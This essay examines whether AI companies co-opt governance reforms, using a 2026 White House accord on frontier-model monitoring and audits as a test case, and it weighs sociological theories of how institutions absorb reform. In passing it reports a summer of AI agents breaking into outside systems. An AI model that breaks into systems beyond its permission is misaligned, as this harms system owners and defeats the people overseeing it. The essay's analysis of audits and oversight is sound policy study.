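# Testing whether AI companies co-opt governance reforms

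## The claim that companies will absorb AI reforms

Co-optation occurs when an organisation under challenge accepts a reform, or takes in the people behind it, in a form that leaves its main conduct and interests unchanged. Critics of AI governance often predict this outcome. They expect the companies to adopt a safety pledge or an outside audit, relabel what they already do, and keep making money the same way. The prediction is plausible but hard to test, because critics can read almost anything a company does as confirmation, taking a refusal as bad faith and an acceptance as proof that the reform was harmless. In September 2026, six technology companies made an agreement with the US president that gives both sides a specific case to argue about.

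### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

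The accord covers frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. Its core is four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, both for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons and for "alignment", which roughly means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems the auditors find. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and said it "may make sense" to write the steps into law later.

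Nobody can enforce the accord. A company that ignores it faces no penalty and answers to no supervising agency, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out, and the text contains neither the names of the auditors nor a technical standard for what they must test. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States criticized the accord's wording. That committee negotiates binding terms with companies when a foreign investment raises security risks, and by law the terms must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The former official argued that a government lawyer would strike both words, because no one could ever show that a company had broken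 a commitment worded that way. This is slightly unfair to the text, which ends with the statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". A journalist or a customer could hold a company to that sentence, but only by embarrassing it publicly.

Other critics objected to the accord's content. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) quotes Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted that the text neither defines "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor proposes a way to measure them. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of generative AI, pointed out that Amodei had called two weeks earlier for slower development and for the regulation of every frontier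 company in the country, and that the accord contains neither. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports both Jarovsky's and Marcus's complaints.

Defenders of the accord made different claims for it. In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg called the leading American laboratories' commitment to internal controls and several layers of audit a "significant positive step". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, who declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" and treated the matter as settled, with Amodei, who told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The difference matters because Amodei's defence, unlike Sacks's, fails if nothing follows the accord.

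After the accord, Trump announced on 4 October a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to ​discuss the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for the internal controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these deadlines, which they could not do with the word "robust", but the deadlines don't settle what an auditor may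 see or what happens after a bad report.

### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

*TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the American sociologist Philip Selznick, is the standard account of co-optation. Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, control floods and produce electricity and fertiliser in a poor region of the South. The Authority's leaders promised to work through local people and institutions, and Selznick wanted to know what that meant in practice. He found two kinds of co-optation, which he defined as the process by which an organisation brings new people or groups into its leadership or policymaking to ward off a threat to its stability or survival.

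In formal co-optation, an organisation that needs to look legitimate or needs help with administration creates visible positions for outsiders but keeps the decisions for itself. Selznick's example was the county farmers' associations that helped run the Authority's fertiliser programme. The farmers did real work, such as choosing which farms would demonstrate the fertiliser, but they did not make the programme's policy.

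In informal co-optation, an organisation shares actual power, usually quietly, with a group strong enough to hurt it, in order to avoid conflict. The Authority handed its agricultural programme to the state agricultural colleges and their extension services, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby of the better-off farmers. This gained the Authority powerful allies in the region. In exchange, it sided with them against other federal agencies that served poorer farmers, and it retreated from its plan to keep a broad belt of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

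Selznick's concept is therefore wider than the complaint people now make about AI companies. In his account of informal co-optation, the organisation changed a lot. Critics who say that a company has co-opted a reform nearly always mean the formal kind, in which outsiders get a seat and the company carries on as before. Both outcomes are possible under the accord. If an external auditor sees only what managers choose to show and has no way to reach the board, the company has shared only the appearance of power. If the auditor's report can make the board committee hold back a model, the company has shared actual power, and it would be a mistake to dismiss that as "co-optation".

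The case's second lesson concerns governments. The Authority was a public body, and the strong private interests around it swayed its policy. In that respect it resembles the White House in 2026 more than it resembles Anthropic or Meta. A government that depends on an industry's goodwill may end up letting the industry help shape policy.

### Three claims inside one objection

"The companies will absorb it" runs together three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

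1. The reform leaves the company's conduct unchanged.
2. The industry reshapes the reform to suit itself.
3. The reform relieves pressure for something stronger.

Evidence for claim 1 has to be about conduct. The claim would be true in the simplest way if companies practised symbolic compliance, which means adopting the visible forms that a rule requires, such as a policy, an office or an annual report, without the conduct that the rule is meant to produce. Decoupling is a broader term for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice, or between its practice and the intended result. The second kind of gap can arise without bad faith, since a company's staff could conscientiously run every test under the accord and still miss a model that breaks into someone else's network.

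Claim 1 also depends on additionality, the part of a company's conduct that would not have happened without the reform. The timing of the accord makes this hard to judge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already committed his company in mid-September to "embedded evaluators", outside testers with a permanent place inside the company. On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns. The accord cannot have caused either step unless OpenAI acted in anticipation of it. The presence of an outside evaluator at OpenAI in January 2027 would therefore be very little evidence of what the accord achieved. A first outside auditor at a company that had made no such pledge would be much better evidence.

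Testing claim 2 requires evidence about how a reform was shaped: who proposed which wording, what the drafts contained, and who met whom. The strongest version of the claim is regulatory capture, in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, comes close to claim 2 in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), where he argues that the accord leaves companies free to set the scope and scale of their own oversight. The companies do want a part in writing the rules. At the G7 summit earlier in the year, their officials proposed a common framework in which governments would share certain oversight responsibilities with the companies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

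None of this shows that the companies weakened the accord. Trump has his own reasons for wanting it weak. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that might slow the industry, which he sees as vital to global competition and the stock market. He would probably have produced a one-page accord without penalties even if all six companies had asked him for a statute. At least one of them did publicly ask for regulation that month. To support claim 2, a critic would need evidence such as an early draft with a penalty clause and a company's request to remove it.

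The relevant evidence for claim 3 is the fate of other, stronger reforms. In the first two months after the signing, that evidence went against the critics, at least on the surface. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the November midterm elections. Incoming committee chairs have promised investigations of AI companies. Members of both parties support bills that would require frontier developers to follow a risk framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm also cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice.

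The accord did not obviously calm the public, if that was its purpose. But claim 3 compares actual public pressure with what it would have been without the accord, and nobody observed an autumn of 2026 without one. The exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so it cannot separate voters who fear rogue models from voters who dislike nearby construction and higher electricity bills. Public pressure also may not lead to a law, because Trump will still be in office when the new Congress sits and can cite the accord as a reason to delay legislation. A better test of claim 3 will be whether lawmakers cite the accord when opposing a compulsory bill, and whether that changes any votes.

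Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. If the external auditors forced real improvements at the weaker companies, and Congress then decided that a law on audits was unnecessary, claim 1 would be false and claim 3 would be true. If the companies wrote the common standards themselves, as the accord invites them to, but the standards still required the most careless companies to do more than before, claim 2 would be true and claim 1 would be false.

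They share a theory about incentives. The former investment-committee official thought the accord's lack of legal force mattered less than its failure to change the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities. If caution reduces a company's revenue or sets it back in the race and brings no benefit in return, one should expect the company to keep the form of a reform but skimp on its substance, lobby for rules that are less expensive to follow, and welcome a mild reform that heads off a severe one. The counterargument is that a public promise can itself change a company's incentives. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and if customers leave a company after a bad audit, which can be measured, the accord has some force even without a law behind it.

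### Who makes the objection, and who answers it

Two groups that agree on little else raise this objection about AI. Critical scholars of technology who study corporate power see AI ethics boards and principles as the latest way large firms have kept legislators from regulating them. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued in a 2019 essay, *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, that talk of ethical AI served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable limits. Wheeler, a former regulator from a different tradition, expressed the same view in *The empty national AI policy framework*, where he wrote "Power does not regulate itself" about an earlier White House document.

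The other group consists of AI safety writers, who mainly fear that advanced models will escape human control. Many of them distrust the companies' safety frameworks, the published policies on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Their reason is that a company can rewrite its own policy as soon as keeping it becomes expensive. The safety advocate Jeff Ladish said of the accord, "Self-regulation isn't working." Ladish could point to that summer's run of AI agents breaking into outside systems. Those break-ins are evidence about results, but they do not show whether the earlier promises had no effect or too little.

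The objection dates back to at least 2023, when the Biden White House obtained its first voluntary commitments from AI companies. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center responded, in comments published by Common Dreams, that such commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". The Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, called the 2023 commitments "only a first step" and asked for enforceable requirements to follow.

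The answer to the objection is also that voluntary practice is a "first step," because it gives later law a tested model. Companies and auditors learn by trial which controls work and what an outsider needs to see, and a legislature can then require every company to do what a few have shown to be feasible. National Law Review adds that companies have technical knowledge that regulators lack, so a statute that spelled out every safeguard could be obsolete soon after it passed. Brookings takes a middle position on the G7 proposal, arguing that governments should accept the companies' offer but bring government and civil society into the standard-setting and make the results enforceable.

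The first-step argument has done poorly so far in Washington. Three years after the 2023 commitments, the White House was again collecting voluntary promises, and the new ones were less detailed. California is a better example for the argument's defenders. Its 2025 statute SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, a kind of document that several of them had already been writing voluntarily. A critic can answer that a law which copies the companies' own paperwork is an example of claim 2. Deciding between these readings requires knowing whether the statute made any company do something it would otherwise have avoided.

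## Theories of how institutions absorb reform and what each predicts

How institutions absorb reform partly determines whether California's SB 53 constrains anyone or only writes the AI companies' own paperwork into law. Scholars have proposed several mechanisms and disagree about what absorption looks like as it happens. Some expect a reform's language to spread while its demands shrink. Others expect every company to adopt the same policies but behave very differently. Still others expect judges to accept a company's policy as proof that it obeyed the law. Most of this work predates the AI industry and draws on factories, schools, courts and welfare offices, so applying it to AI companies is an extrapolation.

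### Critical theory

Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher of the Frankfurt School, gave the broadest account in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He argued that advanced industrial society weakens its opponents mainly by satisfying people. Mass production raises living standards, people come to want what the economy can supply, and workers who might have opposed the system gain a stake in it. Demands the system cannot meet then begin to sound unrealistic, or even meaningless.

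One of his examples shows the last step. Researchers at the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory near Chicago, interviewed workers about their grievances and found the complaint "wages are too low" too vague to use. They translated it into a statement about one man, whose wife was ill and whose pay did not cover his bills. Management could then do something about his situation and no longer had to answer a complaint about wages in general.

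A complaint about AI could be translated in the same way. "The companies are moving too fast" might become a finding that one model needs two more weeks of testing. Marcuse's account predicts that companies will narrow general demands about pace or control in this way when they turn them into policy, and a researcher could check for this by comparing critics' open letters with the policies that followed. It would count against the account if a company accepted the general demand in a form that outsiders could enforce, such as a limit on how quickly it trains successive models. But specific complaints are not always evasions. The man at the Hawthorne Works presumably wanted the money, and engineers can fix a specific defect.

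The rest of Marcuse's theory is much harder to test because its two hypotheses, taken together, are compatible with any outcome. He wrote in his introduction that he would waver between the hypothesis that advanced industrial society can contain fundamental change for the foreseeable future and the hypothesis that forces exist which may break this containment.

The French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello made a more definite claim and had better evidence. In *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (1999), they compared French management texts of the 1960s and 1990s to see what employers had learned from the revolt of May 1968. They distinguished that period's "social critique" of poverty, inequality and exploitation from its "artistic critique" of hierarchy and routine for stifling people's freedom and creativity.

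In their account, employers first responded to the social critique with higher wages and more job security, which was expensive and did not restore order in the workplace. From the mid-1970s employers turned to the artistic critique and offered autonomy, flexible hours and work in small project teams. Workers gained some freedom but lost much of their security, and the unions, which had organised around the large stable firm, grew weaker. By the 1990s management writers were praising creativity and mobility in language the students of 1968 might have used.

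Boltanski and Chiapello's theory predicts that companies absorb a critique selectively, taking up the parts that help them make money and leaving the rest. Absorption in this sense can involve a great deal of change, as it did in French firms. An AI company can sell reliability, so it has a commercial reason to listen to people who worry about uncontrollable models. It has less reason to listen to people who object to its ownership or to the jobs it may eliminate. The White House accord fits this pattern, since its four layers of control deal with dangerous capabilities and alignment but leave out jobs and ownership. This is weak evidence, however, because the signatories were writing about safety in the first place. A stronger test would rank critics' safety demands by their cost to the companies before anyone adopts them. If the companies then adopted expensive demands as readily as cheap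 ones, the theory would be wrong about this industry.

André Gorz, an Austrian-French social philosopher, was more hopeful about reform. In *Strategy for Labor* (1964) he separated "reformist reforms", which accept what the existing system considers practical, from "non-reformist reforms", which start from what people need and shift power towards those who demand them. He thought you often can't tell which kind a reform is from the demand alone. A campaign for half a million new homes a year could lead to public building on expropriated land or to public subsidies for private developers.

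In Gorz's theory, managers who keep control of how a reform works will adapt it to their existing goals once the pressure falls. If the reform gives other people a lasting power to decide, those people can defend it and use it to win more. The theory's prediction for an external AI audit therefore depends on who can stop a release after a bad result. Gorz would expect an audit that only advises managers to lose its effect, and one with a binding veto to keep it. The theory would be weakened if an advisory audit continued to change releases for years, or if the holders of a binding veto never used it even when the evidence plainly called for it.

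### Formal structure as ceremony

Organisations can also absorb a reform without anyone intending it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why so many organisations have the same departments and procedures, even where these seem to have little to do with the daily work. They argued that a society comes to regard certain structures, such as a personnel department or a safety programme, as the proper and rational way to run things. Organisations adopt these structures because they bring legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the work improves.

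General rules fit particular situations badly and often conflict with one another. Enforcing every rule strictly would require close inspection, which would create a record of the failures and contradictions. Managers therefore let daily work diverge from the formal structure. This is called decoupling, and critics suspect AI companies of it. Managers delegate the work to professionals and trust them to do it properly, keep the organisation's goals vague, and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement.

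Meyer and Rowan observed that accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies help to sustain decoupling, because they also avoid close inspection and tend to accept credentials at face value. An external auditor is therefore not enough by itself, since the auditor may do the same. Meyer and Rowan did not think that such ceremony was necessarily fraud. Staff who believe in the formal structure often work hard behind the scenes to get good results. They also took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society well or badly.

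Their theory predicts that organisations in one industry will look alike on paper but differ widely in practice. If this holds for the accord, all six signatories would have an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee, but the hours of testing, the auditor's access and the number of delayed releases would vary from company to company with little relation to the paperwork. If the companies' practices also converged, that would count against the theory.

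DiMaggio and Powell (1983) offered a rival account. They argued that organisations in a highly structured field tend to become alike in structure, culture and output as each tries sensibly to deal with uncertainty. Evidence that companies' practices have converged would favour this account, but a researcher would still have to ask how good the shared practice is, because six companies that all test carelessly are as uniform as six that all test thoroughly.

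Meyer and Rowan's theory also predicts differences within a single company. They expected an organization's structure to be closely linked to its work where outsiders can easily judge the output, because customers then inspect it and efficiency decides who succeeds, and to be ceremonial where the output is hard to appraise. Testers can observe fairly directly whether a model breaks into a practice network, but it is much harder to establish whether a model is aligned. So a company's commitments on alignment should be less closely tied to its practice than its commitments on cyberattack. If both kinds of commitment shaped release decisions equally, the theory would have failed where it should work best.

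Meyer and Rowan also proposed that such organisations try to minimise inspection. Sam Altman's offer to let "embedded evaluators" into OpenAI seems to be only weak evidence against this so far, because Meyer and Rowan added that organisations turn the inspections they can't avoid into rituals. The evidence would be stronger if the evaluators could choose their own tests and report bad results without the company's permission. Researchers should fix those criteria before they see the arrangement. Otherwise, the theory will seem to be confirmed whether or not OpenAI lets evaluators in.

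### Companies' policies as the meaning of the law

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, extended this line of thought from organisations to the courts. Her theory of legal endogeneity explains how regulated organisations' own practices come to define what counts as obeying the law. She developed it from American employment law and set it out most fully in *Working Law* (2016).

1. A legislature passes a law with broad aims and vague terms. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination in employment but said little about what an employer had to do to comply.
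2. Employers, unsure what the law requires, create visible signs of compliance, such as anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures.
3. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these structures from firm to firm as protection against lawsuits. In the process they recast legal rights as matters of good management.
4. The structures become so familiar that employees and their lawyers treat them as a sign of fair treatment.
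5. Judges begin to do the same, and defer to the structures without asking whether they work.

In 1998, the US Supreme Court gave legal weight to complaint procedures that employers had invented themselves. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, it gave employers a defence against some claims of sexual harassment by supervisors. An employer can use the defence if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered.

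Edelman's theory applies easily to SB 53, which leaves much of a safety framework's content to the company that writes it. The theory predicts that judges and regulators will increasingly cite the existence of a framework as evidence of reasonable care, without examining whether its safeguards worked. A court or agency that regularly examined the safeguards themselves, or set a standard that most companies did not already meet, would count against this prediction. Edelman and her colleagues tested the prediction for employment law by studying court opinions, but there are too few rulings on frontier AI to do the same yet.

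Another history of the same Civil Rights Act supports nearly the opposite conclusion. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen draw on Robert Lieberman's work on the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that the Act created. Congress made the law weak more or less on purpose, to get it passed. The agency's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly, which produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

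Both histories can be true. Courts may have widened the kinds of discrimination that the law covered and, in the same decades, become too willing to accept an employer's procedures as an answer. But a critic who knew only Edelman's history would expect a vague AI statute to weaken over time, while Lieberman's alone would suggest that it would grow stronger. Which happens depends largely on who brings the cases and whether an agency and outside groups have the money and motive to pursue them, not on vagueness alone.

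### Four kinds of gradual change

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four ways rules change gradually, building on earlier work by Thelen and the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck.

| Type | What happens | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Congress cancels SB 53 and puts a national law in its place |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones, which stay in force | California adds a compulsory outside audit to SB 53's duty to publish |
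| Drift | The rules stay the same, but their effect changes because conditions change and nobody updates them | A law covers only models above a fixed amount of training computation, and developers learn to build dangerous models below it |
| Conversion | The rules stay the same, but people interpret or use them in a new way | Companies come to use their published safety frameworks mainly as a defence in lawsuits |

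None of the four is the same as co-optation. Layering, for example, can weaken an institution or strengthen it. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private pensions, which the conservatives hoped would slowly shift the balance towards private provision. Under Brazil's military dictatorship, by contrast, health activists built municipal services within and beside the centralised system, and these became the foundation of a universal health service. A compulsory audit layered on top of SB 53 would strengthen the statute, while a clause exempting signatories of the White House accord would weaken it.

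Conversion, too, can strengthen or weaken a reform. American employment law grew stronger when its enforcers expanded it. In France, a Socialist government passed the Auroux laws in the early 1980s to strengthen trade unions by giving workers more say inside each firm. Employers instead used ambiguities in the laws to develop company-specific forms of representation that competed with the unions, and collective bargaining grew weaker. Similarly, a company could convert a published safety framework into a legal shield, or an energetic attorney general could convert it into a list of promises that the company must keep.

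Mahoney and Thelen offer more of a test than a vocabulary that fits every outcome, because they predict when each kind of change will occur. Their predictions depend on whether defenders of the existing arrangement can easily block change and whether the people who apply the rules have much discretion. When change is easy to block, they expect layering if discretion is narrow and drift if it is wide. When change is hard to block, they expect displacement if discretion is narrow and conversion if it is wide.

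The accord leaves its signatories very wide discretion. New legislation also looks easy to block, at least in Washington, where Trump can veto a bill and the incoming Democratic majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override him. So the theory predicts drift, in which the accord stays as written, models acquire abilities that its audits don't cover, and nobody revises the audits. Researchers could test this by comparing the first version of the companies' promised internal standards with later ones. If the signatories kept tightening the standards as new dangers appeared, the prediction would be wrong.

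One could reasonably object that a signatory can change how it applies the accord without asking Congress or anyone else, which suggests that blocking is hard and conversion is more likely. Mahoney and Thelen's scheme provides a test only if the analyst settles such questions before looking at the outcome.

They also classify the people who bring about change, and one of their types resembles the critics' picture of an AI company. "Parasitic symbionts" follow the letter of a rule while violating its spirit, but they depend on the rule's survival because they profit from it. Mahoney and Thelen's example, from research by Ato Onoma, is a trade in fake land documents in Kenya. Fraudsters could sell the fakes only because people trusted land documents, and politicians who gained from the trade declined to stop it. As the fakes multiplied, they threatened the trust on which the fraud relied. Hollow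 AI audits could have the same effect. One company can benefit from a hollow audit as long as most audits are sound, but if hollow audits became common, customers and insurers would start to ignore all audits. Companies with thorough audits would then have a commercial reason to expose the hollow ones. If they did, that would be evidence against the view that AI companies behave as parasites.

### What challengers win

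The theories so far describe reform from the institution's side. The sociologist William Gamson studied it from the challengers' side in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which followed 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. In *Was It Worth the Effort?*, a review of research on the effects of social movements, Giugni (1998) judged Gamson's study perhaps still the most systematic attempt to measure movements' success.

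Gamson measured a group's success in two ways. He asked whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it claimed to represent, for instance by consulting or negotiating with it. He also asked whether those people gained the new advantages the group sought. Combining the answers gives four possible outcomes.

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
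| **Opponents accepted the group** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Opponents did not accept the group** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

Co-optation in Gamson's scheme is acceptance without advantages, which matches the formal co-optation that Selznick found among the Tennessee Valley's farmers. Researchers can also count cases of it. Most of Gamson's groups ended in full response or collapse, so the critics are predicting an outcome that was uncommon among those groups. The comparison is limited because unions and reform societies before 1945 faced very different opponents, and a cause that an institution absorbed early enough might never have produced a challenging group for Gamson to find.

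Pre-emption deserves more attention than it gets in arguments about AI. An AI company might refuse to meet its critics, dismiss them in public, and still adopt the safeguard they asked for. Someone who judged reform by counting outsiders on advisory boards would record this as a failure and a powerless advisory board as a success. Giugni describes how Greenpeace called for a boycott of Shell in 1995 over the company's plan to dispose of the Brent Spar oil installation in the North Sea. Shell's sales fell considerably, and it abandoned the plan, which was a clear gain whatever the company thought of its critics. Giugni warns that even here one can't rule out in advance that someone else, such as a politician, caused the decision.

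The classification is harder to apply to AI than to a nineteenth-century union. Gamson assumed that challengers stand outside the organisations they challenge, but many people who worry about advanced AI work for the companies that build it. Their acceptance is therefore almost automatic and isn't very informative. Advantages are also hard to score when challengers want different things. For example, a new round of testing is a gain for someone who wanted better tests but has almost no value for someone who wanted development to stop.

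Gamson also found that groups were more successful if they had a single demand rather than many, used disruptive tactics, or had a centralised, bureaucratic organisation free of factional splits. Several later reanalyses of his data confirmed the main findings at least in part, and two of them found that groups had more success when they did not aim to displace their opponents. However, Jack Goldstone's reanalysis cast serious doubt on the results and put more weight on the political situation around a group. If Gamson is right, a well-organised AI safety group with a narrow demand should turn its access to companies into real changes. Repeated cases in which such groups gained only access would be evidence against his findings.

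Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who studied poor people's movements and American welfare policy, drew nearly the opposite lesson about organisation, arguing that movements win through disruption and have a better chance if they avoid building strong organisations. They also argued that governments expand welfare to restore order during unrest and usually withdraw the concessions once the unrest subsides. Giugni reviewed a large body of research on the American urban riots of the 1960s and found no clear answer on whether this thesis holds. Applied to AI, their account predicts that safeguards companies adopt after a frightening incident should weaken once public attention moves elsewhere. If the safeguards survive a long quiet period, the account does not fit.

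Timing can also mislead in the other direction. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of the British House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish. Instead, governments reduced its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and later removed most of the hereditary members. The chamber eventually became a significant defender of civil liberties. An observer in 1959 could reasonably have concluded that the aristocracy had absorbed half a century of reform. Any test of co-optation therefore needs a date for judging the result, and preferably more than one.

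A final theory treats co-optation as a sequence of stages. Patrick Coy and Timothy Hedeen developed it in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005) from the history of community mediation in the United States. The movement arose in the late 1970s as an alternative to the courts, which its founders thought were slow, expensive and unresponsive. They wanted volunteers and local people to control how neighbours settled disputes, and they cared about social justice as well as efficiency. Over the next 25 years it became an established institution with close ties to the courts, which co-opted it to varying degrees.

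A model with stages is useful because it predicts the order of events. Independent groups that test AI models might follow a similar order, first adopting the companies' vocabulary, then coming to depend on them for access, money or staff, and finally changing their purpose from deciding whether a model is fit for release to helping the company release it. A group that kept its original purpose through years of dependence would be evidence against this sequence. So would a group that changed its purpose before it had any dealings with the companies, since something else must have caused the change.

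### Predictions and disconfirming observations

The table states each theory's prediction for AI companies or AI rules, with an observation that would count against it.

| Theory | Prediction | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| Marcuse: translation of dissent | General demands about pace or control become narrow technical fixes in company policy | A company accepts the general demand in a form that outsiders can enforce |
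| Boltanski and Chiapello: selective uptake | Companies adopt the demands that help them make money and leave the rest | Companies adopt costly demands as readily as cheap ones |
| Gorz: reform and power | Audits that only advise managers lose their effect, while audits with a binding veto keep it | An advisory audit changes releases for years, or auditors with a veto fail to use it when the evidence calls for it |
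| Meyer and Rowan: ceremony | Companies have similar policies and offices but very different practice | Practice converges along with the policies |
| DiMaggio and Powell: convergence | Companies become alike in practice as well as in structure | Companies with the same structures continue to differ widely in practice |
| Edelman: legal endogeneity | Courts and regulators accept a published framework as compliance without asking whether it works | Courts or regulators regularly examine results, or demand more than most companies already do |
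| Mahoney and Thelen: gradual change | Where blocking is easy and discretion wide, rules stay fixed while technology outgrows them | Signatories keep tightening the accord's standards as new dangers appear |
| Gamson: acceptance and advantages | Well-organised groups with one narrow demand turn access into real changes | Such groups repeatedly gain access and nothing else |
| Piven and Cloward: concessions under pressure | Safeguards weaken once public attention falls | Safeguards survive a long quiet period |
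| Coy and Hedeen: stages | Independent evaluators grow dependent on companies first and change their purpose afterwards | Evaluators keep their purpose despite dependence, or change it before any dependence exists |

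## What would count as proof

An observation counts against a theory only if the theory's supporters agree that it does, preferably before anyone makes the observation. Arguments about co-optation often lack such an agreement. A critic may call it resistance when an AI company refuses outside auditors and co-optation when the company accepts them. Either judgement could be right about a particular company, but if a critic is ready to make both, no decision about auditors could change that critic's belief.

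The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out something that could in principle happen. He thought the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority, failed this test. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Adler could say that the first man needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and that the second needed to prove to himself that he dared to attempt a rescue. Since the explanation fits both men equally well, neither man's behaviour is evidence for it.

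Critics can treat the strictness of a law in the same way. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the law professor Cary Coglianese observed that people on the left see capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, while people on the right see it in strict laws that burden small firms and new competitors. A large AI company could indeed gain from a weak law that costs it nothing, or from a strict one that a start-up cannot afford to obey. The problem arises when a critic chooses between these explanations only after reading the law.

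Critics can also use the charge to discredit anyone who disputes it. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, complains that accusers no longer have to show why a policy harms the public, because they can dismiss its defenders as tools of special interests. Critics can even treat a lack of evidence as support for the charge. Karthik Ramanna argued in ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, that the kind of capture researchers can firmly establish is simply corruption, and that most companies find subtler methods that prosecutors and statisticians miss. He is probably right that subtle influence leaves fewer traces, but that doesn't make a clean record evidence of subtle influence.

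Defenders of voluntary reform can also defend their view whatever Congress does. If Congress passes a strict AI law, they can call the White House accord a successful first step, and if it passes nothing, they can say the accord needs more time. Amodei's description of the accord as "a start" becomes testable only when someone names a date by which the next step must follow.

### Futility and the question of who benefits

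In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman described an argument closely related to the co-optation charge. The "futility thesis", as he called it, holds that an attempt to change society will fail because it leaves the deeper structure intact. His examples included the Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, who held that a small elite would go on ruling however many people got the vote. Hirschman thought that people who argue this way usually announce failure too early, before reformers have had time to learn from a disappointing result and correct it. He also noticed that the futility thesis is hard to reconcile with another common argument, that reforms backfire, because a society too rigid to respond to a reform can hardly also respond to it violently.

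A critic can avoid that contradiction by claiming separately that the accord does not change the companies' conduct and that it makes Congress less likely to pass a law.

The futility thesis has also failed at least once on a large scale. By the 1970s, many economists and politicians believed that American airlines and trucking companies had captured their regulators. The regulators' leaders came to accept the criticism and began dismantling the rules that limited competition, and Congress followed. According to the history by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk that Wallach recounts, the industries were surprisingly passive in giving way. If the capture had been as complete as its theorists believed, the industries should have been able to prevent deregulation.

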